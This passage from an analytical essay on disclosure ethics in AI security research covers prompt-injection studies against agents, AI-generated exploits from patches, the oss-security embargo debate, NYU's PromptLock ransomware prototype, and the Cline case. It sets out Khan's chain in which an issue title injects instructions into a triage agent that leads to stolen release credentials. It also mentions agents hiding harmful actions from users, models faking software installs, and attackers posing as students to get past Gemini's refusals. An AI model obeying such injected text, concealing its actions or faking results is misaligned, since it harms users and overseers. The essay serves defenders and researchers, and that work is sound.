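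Published defences will also probably stop fewer attacks than the reported improvements suggest once attackers have studied them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to their defence, and Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test their detector against an attacker who rewrites the condition to avoid it.

The people in Anthropic's interviews had almost nothing to gain from the publication of Li's findings. Li asked the company to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that its removal of some details was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Publication could still improve how others release interviews, so its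 benefits and risks fall on different people.

### Simulated targets and real models

Pan and colleagues stress that they attacked no commercial research product, and Wang and colleagues say their experiments posed no risk to real users. These precautions made the experiments safer, but they do not show that publishing the results is safe, because simulations often use commercial models.

A public competition in 2026 provides some of the best evidence on how far attacks carry over from one simulated setting to another. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) invited people to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer.

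The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low average leaves a risk, because an attacker can try many times and then reuse what works. The researchers identified attack strategies that transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families.

Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also warn that the competition may have inflated transfer between models, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next. All the transfer was between simulations, so the results don't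 show how many of the attacks would get through a finished product's other defences.

Wang and colleagues found that their attack could transfer to commercial models. Text they prepared using only open models succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 24.0% of tests. After they improved the text using information from GPT-4o's interface, it also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87.3% of tests. The reviews and other data were still test material, but an attacker would not have needed access to Google's model to prepare the attack.

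Szczepaniak and colleagues then tested real products. Dormant instructions succeeded 16.5% of the time on average across the seven models in the benchmark, and between 43% and 83% in the nine products. These results show that researchers cannot rely on a product's extra safeguards to make a simulated attack harmless. However, the two sets of tests differed and each product had only 30 trials, so products are not necessarily weaker than simulations in general.

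A simulated target is therefore a weak reason for not notifying anyone. Even if the mailbox is invented, the model has a vendor and the open-source agent that a researcher has copied has maintainers. Pan and colleagues could have sent their results to the maintainers of three identifiable projects without delaying publication for long.

### Notice and restricted access

Coordinated disclosure depends on when vendors are notified, as well as whether they are. Szczepaniak and colleagues say that they follow coordinated disclosure, but they had not finished notifying vendors when their preprint appeared. The preprint names all nine products and explains the method, so some vendors may have learned of the problem by reading it. The researchers reduced the risk of publishing early by withholding working attacks on those products, but a reader could still try to build one from the explanation.

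Restricted access is meant to help defenders without giving the same material to everyone else. How well it works depends on who approves requests and what they check. Wang and colleagues ask people to state their purpose, but an attacker can lie. Szczepaniak and colleagues promise vetting without saying what it involves. Owiredu-Ashley, who worked independently and without institutional funding, offers summaries of two withheld test goals to "verified AI safety researchers" and would apparently have to verify them alone. None of these arrangements lets the researchers recall material they have sent.

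Alotaibi and Ahmed publish their tool but withhold the attacks it found. They say that practitioners can use the tool to generate their own collections of attacks. A capable attacker can do the same, so withholding the attacks offers little protection.

The competition's organisers divided access more carefully. They gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes that test AI systems. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the partners, but not Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate. The organisers publicly released the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, that had not worked on any of the closed models. Because they checked this before the release, they had evidence that publishing the attacks added little risk.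 That evidence applies only to the models they tested, and people who run Qwen still bear some risk.

### Research ethics and reproducible results

Szczepaniak and colleagues base their ethics statement on the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the principles of medical and behavioural research ethics to research on computer systems and networks. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Beneficence requires comparing benefits and harms, much like the comparison above, while justice also requires considering who receives the benefits and who bears the harms.

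That second question is easy to overlook when looking only at a total. An attack paper may help large vendors, which can retrain a model, while exposing small companies that cannot. Li pays unusual attention to the people exposed, listing how being identified could damage an interviewee's reputation or relations with colleagues. The other statements are mostly about users in general and include little on which users would remain at risk if a vendor did nothing.

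Formal review may not fill this gap. Universities have review boards for research on human subjects, but Szczepaniak and colleagues and Owiredu-Ashley both say their work involved no human subjects and needed no such review. Attack experiments are often run on software and test accounts, even though publishing the results may affect millions of people. Much of the judgement therefore rests with the researchers and the conference reviewers.

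Conferences also want results that others can reproduce. USENIX Security, one of the main conferences in the field, introduced an open-science policy for its 2025 meeting, under which authors share their code and data by default and have to justify anything they hold back. The conference also asked them to discuss the ethics of their work. An attack paper can satisfy both demands, but the material reviewers most need to check its results is often also the most useful to an attacker.

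The contradictory statements in *ObliInjection* about access to its code may result from this pressure. Pan and colleagues try to resolve it by releasing their evaluation code, aggregate results and defence while withholding the false documents. Other researchers can then check how Pan's team calculated the scores and test the defence on their own attacks, but they cannot repeat the main experiment with the same documents, so they have to take part of the result on trust.

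Dziemian and colleagues offer another way to check results without publishing the attacks. They assembled a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks and released the testing environment without most of the attack text. Researchers can run their own attacks in the environment or ask the organisers to test a model on the full benchmark. Outsiders can therefore get comparable results without seeing the withheld attacks, but they rely on the organisers to keep running the tests and to do so fairly.

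## Whether a description without code still protects

Several of the researchers in the last section described their method but withheld the working attacks. Withholding an attack protects people only while rebuilding it takes more effort than an attacker will make. For conventional software, rebuilding used to take a lot of effort. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, mention an earlier project in which 43 people with security expertise spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux vulnerabilities, or about ten hours on each. With AI systems, this work now takes much less effort.

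### From public reports to working exploits

Fang and co-authors (2024) ran an early test on vulnerabilities that were public but still unpatched. A GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of those in their dataset, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none.

A year later, Ullah and colleagues built CVE-Genie, a system of agents. Given a CVE entry, it gathers public information about the vulnerability, installs the affected version of the software, writes an exploit, and writes a separate program to check that the exploit works. Other agents review each stage, partly because models that failed to install the real software sometimes built a simple imitation of it instead.

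CVE-Genie reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44.

These figures are weaker evidence about bare descriptions than they seem, because CVE-Genie also had the vulnerable source code, the patch if one was public, and the text of any advisory, which often included a proof of concept. When it did, the agent mainly had to get existing code to run. A reproduction can also fall well short of a useful attack. In the paper's start-to-finish example, the exploit only crashes a program.

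But many of the failures happened while installing the software. In a pilot on 60 CVEs, the best model installed the software for 32, and the system then produced valid exploits for 16 of those. An attacker who already has access to a running copy could skip the installation.

Ullah and colleagues published the system, the reproduced vulnerabilities and the full logs to give researchers realistic test material. The bugs were already public, but advisories often omit exploit code for ethical reasons, as they note, and anyone can now download a tool that tries to generate the missing code.

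### From patches to working exploits

The strongest results from 2026 come from tests that start with a patch. Once a vendor releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could do this with the company's safeguards turned off.

For Firefox, the models received the source code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and the program before and after the fix, but not the advisory. Windows source code is not public, so the models received the compiled files, an analysis of the differences between them, and Microsoft's short advisory. The researchers first asked for a crash that occurred only in the unpatched version, then for an exploit that took control.

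| Model | Firefox crashes (18 patches) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (21 patches) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Both models could usually find and trigger the bug, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning a crash into an exploit. It wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

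Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the tests cover only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked on the browser's JavaScript engine running alone, and the Windows exploits work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues note that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

When Xiao and colleagues published in June, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners. By the end of October, people could get similar results without Anthropic's permission. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

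For open-source software, withholding the advisory or the proof of concept may achieve little once the fix is public. In the Firefox cases that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap between the public fix and the release was 19 days.

### Attacks in practice

Attackers do not yet seem to be keeping up with these demonstrations. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared claims about AI and vulnerability research with a decade of public records. Among new CVEs that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed as exploited within 90 days, the median time to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

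Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations, but the records are not enough to distinguish between them. Defenders may be handling more severe bugs at the same pace. Or attackers may not be using these systems at scale, or may be using them in ways that do not appear in the catalogues.

Attackers were often fast even before AI could help them. Lbath and colleagues report that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack, as measured by the security company Mandiant, fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Some attacks now come within hours. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after the flaw was disclosed, and one in the software Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. These figures do not distinguish attackers who rebuilt an exploit from those who copied one.

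### Why attacks on agents may differ

None of these experiments tested whether a model could rebuild a prompt injection from a published description, and the results for software bugs may not apply to prompt injections. When the vendor of a hosted assistant changes its defences, outsiders have no patch to compare. Every trial also goes through the vendor's servers, where staff may notice it and close the account. And a prompt injection that works once may fail the next time, so an attacker needs wording that works reliably.

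Other differences make the attacker's work easier. Any language model can write a prompt injection in many variants. Testing them requires only an account, and the attacker can see at once whether the injection worked. The laborious part of the Windows tests, getting from a crash to control of the machine, has no obvious equivalent here. Someone who has read a description of the method could therefore probably find a working version quickly. This is an inference from how the attacks work. An experiment could test it by giving people descriptions at different levels of detail and timing how long they take to produce a working attack.

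### The oss-security debate

A second problem for secrecy is that when bugs are easy to find, someone else may find one before anyone publishes a description. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, raised this on 28 April 2026 in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security (Stanley, 2026). He wrote that his projects were constantly receiving large numbers of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that any bug found this way was "trivially discoverable by others", which would make an embargo pointless. He also worried that AI companies train on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a model for help with a secret bug might leak it. He asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce these risks.

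Jacob Bachmeyer wanted to go further and refuse embargoes for bugs found with public models. He argued that maintainers should treat such bugs as already public, because they cannot know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. A well-meaning researcher who finds the same bug will send a duplicate report, but a criminal will attack while the project is still keeping the bug secret.

Maintainers had evidence that different people were reporting the same bugs. Clemens Lang, of Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues during the embargo. Greg KH said the Linux kernel was getting duplicate reports within a few days, before developers could merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall of Samba, a file-sharing project, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once.

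This would be a big change from when 90-day embargoes became common. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. If those rediscoveries are spread evenly over the year, only about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities would be rediscovered during a 90-day embargo. Bagnall's figure is one maintainer's impression and covers an unstated period, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

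Other contributors doubted that the bugs were so easy to find. Greg Dahlman distinguished a bug that someone finds with a small model on a home computer from one that takes Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Some of Stanley's colleagues similarly argued to him in private that saying anyone can find a bug with a slow and expensive service means little more than saying any bug can be found with enough time and money. Willy Tarreau thought determination mattered more than the strength of the model, since an attacker could run a small model several times and guide it to search further.

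The risk of leaks through training looks smaller. Dahlman pointed out that the lists already limited embargoes to 14 days, far less than the time it takes to train a large model. Stanley's own projects allowed up to 90 days. Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a public model.

In a second post, Stanley explained the problems secrecy was causing his projects. They were handling so many private reports that embargoes were being broken by accident before fixes were ready. Making the reports public immediately would let many more people help. Bachmeyer added that these problems can delay the patch, leaving users exposed for longer.

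Both maintainers and people who report bugs objected to openness. Dahlman argued that dropping an embargo does not reduce the work or put fixes in place, and that treating every report as an emergency slows developers down. ROI AI, a company that had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, called it careless to make reports public because they give attackers a roadmap. It doubted the claims about duplicates because nobody had told it that any of its reports was one. ROI AI later wrote that it would not have reported one serious bug if it had known OpenStack would make the report public. The company was promoting AI tools for this kind of work, but there is a real risk that some people may stop reporting bugs if they lose control over when those bugs become public.

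As a compromise in his own releases, Tarreau removed unneeded details from the notes that accompany each code change, merged the fix and issued a new version. Yves-Alexis Perez replied, in a message that Greg KH quotes, that this also hides security fixes from people who build on the software and need to know which updates are urgent. The Firefox experiments suggest another limit, since the models worked without an advisory, although Xiao and colleagues had already selected the security patches for them. Tarreau's method may still help if attackers have trouble picking out the important fix among many routine changes.

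Stanley's view changed little. He would keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using shared AI services on secret bugs. The Linux kernel maintainers went further and now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as public, according to Lbath and colleagues.

### Shorter embargoes

Bagnall argued that language models make bugs easier to rediscover, which weakens the case for secrecy. But they also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, which is the main difficulty with shorter embargoes. He concluded that it was becoming more important for everyone to patch at the same time. In the last section's inequality, easier rediscovery raises N, the number of attackers who would have the method anyway, and easier exploit-building raises E, the number who gain it from publication.

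A case from October 2026 supports the argument for speed. Lbath and colleagues recount that three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language used to build websites, within six weeks, and that attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. A shorter embargo might have helped, but only if a fix had been ready.

Fixes often take longer than the new deadlines allow. At the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and passes them on to vendors, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's median in 2026 was 16 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system. Chrome could typically meet a 30-day deadline for such reports, but vendors like those the Zero Day Initiative reports to would have to work about three times as fast.

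Volunteer projects may find it even harder. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had fixed 25% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported after an outside firm reviewed them, but only 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the review may not explain the gap. Still, these maintainers seem to lack time to assess reports and write patches, and a shorter deadline doesn't help with either. Lucas Holt, whom Stanley quotes, asked people who disclose vulnerabilities publicly to at least include a possible patch.

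Short embargoes are therefore easier to justify for vendors that have the staff to fix a bug quickly and can deliver updates automatically. If a volunteer project has hundreds of reports waiting, publishing after 30 days could give attackers a description long before users have a fix.

### How long each level of detail protects

In conventional software, only the first two of the five levels of detail, the class of weakness and the scenario, still leave an attacker with a lot of searching to do. Even that protection can be brief, because other people are rediscovering some Linux bugs within days. A public patch reveals about as much as a description of the method, even if the advisory omits details. Once a patch is public, withholding the payload may delay a well-equipped attacker by an hour to a day and cost them a few thousand dollars or less. Withholding it protects for longer against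 people who would only copy a finished exploit, and for bugs that current models can't exploit, which included 10 of the 18 in the Firefox test.

With AI agents, too, an attacker who has only a scenario must still do most of the work of finding an attack that succeeds. Once the method is public, withholding the exact text of the attack probably delays someone willing to experiment by only hours or days. That is long enough for a vendor to add a confirmation step or block a route for sending data out, if the researcher told the vendor before publishing.

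## The university ransomware prototype mistaken for malware

Withholding an attack also means keeping working copies of it away from strangers. In August 2025, researchers at New York University (NYU) uploaded a prototype of AI-driven ransomware to a public malware-scanning site, where a security company found it and announced it as a new threat. Ransomware steals a victim's files or makes them unreadable, then demands payment. The team had run the prototype only on test machines, as they explained in their paper, but an analyst who found the file could not have known that.

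### From upload to correction

The site, VirusTotal, belongs to Google and scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the Slovak security company ESET, checks its new uploads every day for unfamiliar threats.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | The NYU team begins its research |
| By 25 or 26 August | The team uploads the prototype, and ESET finds it |
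| 26 August | ESET announces "PromptLock", the first known AI-powered ransomware |
| 28 August | The team's paper appears online |
| By 3 September | The team contacts ESET |
| 3 September | ESET adds an update to its announcement |

The start date comes from Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper. Accounts of the discovery differ by a day. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* dates it to 25 August, while Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025) dates it to the morning of 26 August, hours before the announcement. It is less clear when ESET learned the truth. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's engineering school, Tandon, dates this to two days after the announcement. If so, ESET took most of a week to update its announcement.

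ESET's mistake was smaller than some later accounts suggest. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that ESET took the files for functional ransomware made by criminals. But ESET (2025) had described PromptLock as a probable proof of concept or work in progress, and had not seen it in any attack. The file supported that description, since a feature for destroying data looked unfinished and the ransom was payable to an address that apparently belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous creator of Bitcoin. ESET still told the public because it felt responsible for informing other defenders.

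ESET did not know who had written the program. In its update, ESET acknowledged the NYU paper but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

### The experiment and its ethics statement

In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), Raz, Udeshi and colleagues built and tested a program that contained prompts for a language model in place of the damaging code found in ordinary ransomware. The model wrote that code during the attack. In their threat model, the attacker already has the program running on the victim's machine with an ordinary user's permissions, and the machine can reach a language model. They left out how the attacker gets in, how the program might spread and how the attacker would negotiate a ransom, so the experiment covers only the middle of an attack.

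The researchers tested the program on a personal computer, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. Each trial used a different mix of 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. They used two OpenAI models that anyone can download.

On average, the models correctly identified 63% and 69% of the sensitive files, but each found fewer than half of those on the controller. The generated code then carried out the intended attack on 90% and 96% of the files the models had chosen. Washington Square News and iTnews merged the two measures, reporting that the models identified 63% to 96% of the sensitive files.

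Other steps were less reliable. The larger model often refused to read private files and completed that step in only 10% to 40% of trials. The smaller model refused less often, but its encryption code contained errors in seven of the eight cases where it ran. A complete attack would have cost about $0.70 at commercial prices.

Raz and colleagues argue that such ransomware is hard to detect because the model writes different code each time. But the program that requests the code stays the same, and Cherepanov pointed out in an interview with ESET that antivirus software can flag that program. The researchers also found that the prototype caused little of the heavy disk activity that usually reveals ransomware, because it targeted only the files it classified as sensitive. This finding may matter more to defenders. The researchers recommend monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoys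 and restricting which programs may contact a language model.

The team's ethics statement, like others of its kind, justifies publication as a way to raise awareness and help develop defences. It also says that "no usable ransomware samples were released". That is hard to reconcile with the upload, which came before the paper, unless "usable" excludes a program that depended on the team's own equipment. The appendices include the requests sent to the model and an example of the encryption code it wrote.

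In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, Md Raz, a doctoral student and the paper's lead author, said the team had withheld scripts, requests to the model and records of the program's behaviour because they feared attackers could use them. But the team had already lost control of the program. ESET had extracted its built-in requests from the uploaded file and given screenshots of them to CyberScoop.

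### Did the program work outside the laboratory?

NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program "won't function outside lab environments". Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* says "the malware does work", but its evidence is NYU's description of the laboratory tests. Both claims can be true, since neither source reports an attempt to run the file outside the lab.

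*PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, from the security-monitoring software company Splunk, provides better evidence. Splunk's researchers found that the file depended on a particular model server and had to supply a replacement. Their equipment was too slow to run the whole sequence properly, so they tested some steps separately. The encryption step worked after "minor tweaks".

NYU's statement is therefore true for someone who opened the file by accident, but a skilled analyst could get parts of the program to work. Google Project Zero defends publishing its demonstration code on similar grounds, but it decides what to release and when. The NYU team apparently never meant to release its program.

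Nobody is known to have used the prototype against a victim. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as a hazard, meaning a credible risk of harm that has not yet occurred.

### A label that analysts can check

iTnews reports that the team uploaded the prototype without clearly marking its academic origin. ESET knew nothing about the source except that somebody in the United States had uploaded it.

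A note inside the file would have helped only a little, because anyone can write one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers who told Gemini they were students or players in a security competition, and sometimes got help that Gemini had previously refused. A criminal could similarly put a university's name in malware, and an analyst who trusted the name would let it through.

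Analysts also cannot reliably recognise research from the way people test it, because a university team that uploads successive test versions can leave much the same trail as a criminal. In September 2025, Google found samples of malware it calls HONESTCUE. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that a single VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different versions, which suggested one person or a small group, possibly testing them against antivirus software. ESET listed seven samples of PromptLock, four for Linux and three for Windows.

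A label is useful only if the analyst can verify it. The NYU team could have computed a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and posted the hashes on a university web page with a contact address. They could also have sent the hashes privately to antivirus companies to keep the project confidential until the paper was ready. Either way, they needed to do it before the upload, since ESET announced its discovery about a day after making it.

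Private testing would have avoided the problem. The team already had an isolated system for recording the program's behaviour and could have installed antivirus products on similar machines. This would have taken more work and probably covered fewer products than VirusTotal, where Raz said no major antivirus vendor detected the file. The extra work seems worth it for a program that can destroy data.

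The researchers could also have limited what a stray copy could do, for example by making the program act only on files created for the experiment. A skilled analyst could remove such a limit, but it would protect people who ran the file by mistake and prevent anyone who copied the program without modifying it from using it in an attack.

ESET might have avoided the confusion by waiting a few days and asking other researchers about the file. It had seen no attacks, so there was no obvious emergency. But ESET reports new threats so that organisations can update their defences, and if the file had belonged to a criminal, waiting would have given them more time. The NYU team could have prevented the mistake much more easily, because only its members knew what the file was.

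### Later malware that uses language models

Google's November 2025 report lists five kinds of malware with new AI features. One is PromptLock, which Google describes as an experimental proof of concept without mentioning NYU. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025), published about ten weeks after ESET's announcement, does not call PromptLock a proof of concept. It names PromptLock beside two of the others just after saying that attackers are using AI-enabled malware in active operations.

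PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL cannot have been copied from the prototype, because Google identified both in June 2025, before the NYU team began its research. PROMPTFLUX was experimental malware that could use Gemini to rewrite its code. PROMPTSTEAL used a language model to generate commands for collecting documents, and APT28, a Russian state-backed group, used it against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation.

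Accounts of two later programs don't link them to the NYU prototype either. HONESTCUE appeared after the publicity about PromptLock, but it uses Gemini to generate code that downloads other malware, and Google compares its method with that of PROMPTFLUX. Techzine's *Google*, an article on a Google report from May 2026, describes PROMPTSPY, which uses Gemini to operate an Android phone through its screen. Some attackers may have learned from the paper without leaving evidence, but the fact that these programs came later is no reason to think so.

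NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* says Google's findings "confirm that attackers are now creating similar malware". The word "now" is misleading, because the two best-documented examples are older than the prototype. One of the five entries in Google's list is NYU's own prototype, which cannot be evidence of what attackers are doing.

Criminals were already using AI for extortion without a program like PromptLock. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* describes a case Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which an attacker targeted at least 17 organisations. The attacker used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks, choose data to steal and write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. This suggests that publishing the general idea added little risk, though it is weaker evidence about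 the risk of releasing a working program.

### Did the publicity help defenders?

Raz told CyberScoop that uploading the file had been "a stroke of luck", because people started discussing defences against a technique nobody had shown before. A university preprint might have reached few of the people who run corporate security. The alarm over PromptLock gave security companies a reason to study a real sample. ESET published hashes for its seven samples and the names its products use when they detect them. Splunk ran the program, recorded its behaviour and released six detection rules. It also urged companies to find out which employees were running language models on their own machines, advice that applies beyond this program.

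Recognising the seven files only protects people from a program that no criminal is known to have used. Splunk's rules are more general, but one of them looks for large numbers of deleted files, whereas the prototype singled out a few sensitive files. Splunk also acknowledges that ordinary software development can produce some of the patterns it saw in its records.

Raz also told iTnews that the mistake showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". This claims too much, since ESET suspected from the start that the program was a proof of concept. Failing to identify who wrote a program is also weak evidence of how well it works.

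Raz acknowledged that coverage spread so widely because reports wrongly presented the program as malware "in the wild", meaning in use outside the laboratory. If researchers gain attention when others mistake their samples for real attacks, they have less reason to label them as research, and analysts will spend more time investigating experiments. The NYU team could instead have given its samples to ESET, Splunk and other companies under an embargo and held the paper until detection rules were ready. Fewer newspapers would have covered it, but defenders would have had the rules on the day the paper came out.

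## The Cline disclosure and the attack that followed

A researcher can also lose control of an attack by testing it where others can watch. Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than 5 million installs by early 2026. On 1 January 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan privately reported a serious flaw in the way its developers released new versions. He got no substantive answer and published the details on 9 February. On 17 February, someone released an altered version of Cline under the company's name. The evidence suggests that the attacker learned about the flaw from Khan's earlier tests, although some accounts suggest that the source was his blog post.

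### From an issue title to the release credentials

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", a public report of a bug or a request. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude and answered each new issue. It ran inside a workflow, an automated job that GitHub starts when a particular event occurs. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explained how a stranger could get from an issue to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software:

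1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in its title. The workflow copies the title into the agent's prompt, which makes this an indirect prompt injection.
2. The agent obeys and installs software that the attacker has prepared. The attacker's code runs during the installation, before the agent can inspect it.
3. That code tampers with the cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. The triage workflow had few permissions of its own, but it shared the cache with a workflow that published a test version of Cline every night.
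4. The nightly workflow loads the tampered files, and the attacker's code copies the release credentials.

Anyone with the credentials for the nightly version could also publish the version that ordinary users receive. The two online stores that carry Cline's extension for code editors tie credentials to the publisher, not to one product. In the npm registry, where people get Cline's command-line version, the nightly and ordinary releases belonged to the same package.

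None of these techniques was new. Khan pointed out that the security company Aikido had already described the same misconfiguration, and he had himself released a tool that automates cache tampering. The danger came from combining them, because the agent gave any GitHub user a way into a system that had been hard for outsiders to reach.

Khan tested the first part of the chain on his own copy of Cline's repository, and Claude followed the planted instruction every time. He never ran the attack on Cline itself.

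### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan sent his report through GitHub's private channel and emailed Cline's security address the same day. On 8 January, after another researcher had tried to reach the team on Discord, he wrote to one of the developers. On 18 January he messaged Cline's chief executive on X. He sent a last email on 7 February and received a ticket number in response.

Two days later he published the whole attack chain, including an example of a working issue title and the settings that made the attack possible. He also advised users to turn off automatic updates and told Cline which workflow to disable.

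Khan had waited 39 days, less than any standard embargo. CERT/CC's 45 days would have ended on 15 February, and a 90-day deadline on 1 April. But the organisations that set these embargoes shorten them when attackers are already using a flaw, and Khan had seen signs of this. He had been checking the public logs of Cline's workflows, which showed that the nightly release had failed several times between 31 January and 3 February in a way that his own tool can cause. He could not tell whether another researcher or a criminal was responsible. His timeline does not mention asking CERT/CC for help in reaching Cline.

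Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of the post. In its first reply, on 10 February, the company thanked Khan for his "responsible disclosure". Khan commented, "I guess full disclosure works?" In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident, Saoud Rizwan (2026) confirms that the workflows were removed within 30 minutes and acknowledges that nobody had dealt with the report before the post.

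### The token that stayed valid

Cline also had to replace any credentials that an attacker might have copied. It replaced those for the two extension stores, but for npm, someone deleted the wrong token (a long string that works like a password) and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that the team then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not include the exposed one.

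On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. He forwarded the information to Cline, which told him the next day that it had replaced all the credentials and had audited every release since 21 December and found none that were unauthorised. The audit could show that nobody had used a stolen credential to publish, but not whether anyone had one.

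At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish an altered version of the command-line package. Cline's program was unchanged, but installing the package also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, according to its report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline took almost eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the right token.

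People downloaded the altered package about 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity's count in The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs judged the impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Krebs on Security (2026) described thousands of systems with a rogue copy of OpenClaw that had "full system access". That fairly describes what OpenClaw can do once it is running, but Plate's explanation suggests that it was not running on most of these machines.

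Cline's advisory rated the incident low severity, which fits the package better than the theft behind it. As Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes, a more ambitious attacker could have put malicious code into the editor extension, which often updates automatically and runs with access to developers' passwords and source code. Snyk, a security company, already had a partnership with Cline, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

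### Did the blog post cause the attack?

Snyk opens its account with Khan's disclosure and continues, "Eight days later, an unknown actor exploited the same flaw". Infobae's *Un hacker instala OpenClaw sin permiso en los ordenadores de varios usuarios* (2026) also places the incident after the disclosure. Both have the order right, but nobody could have exploited the flaw on 17 February, because Cline had removed the workflow eight days earlier. The attacker used a token that someone had already stolen.

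A reader of the post had very little time to carry out the theft. The triage agent was available for at most half an hour after the post appeared. The theft also required a nightly release to run before Cline stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache, which it did the same day.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the security researcher Michael Bargury (2026) found evidence of an earlier attack. He investigated with Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, and searched a public archive that preserves GitHub activity even after users delete it. He recovered an issue that a stranger had opened on Cline's repository at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. Its title contained a prompt injection. About five minutes later, the same account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues over the next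 three days.

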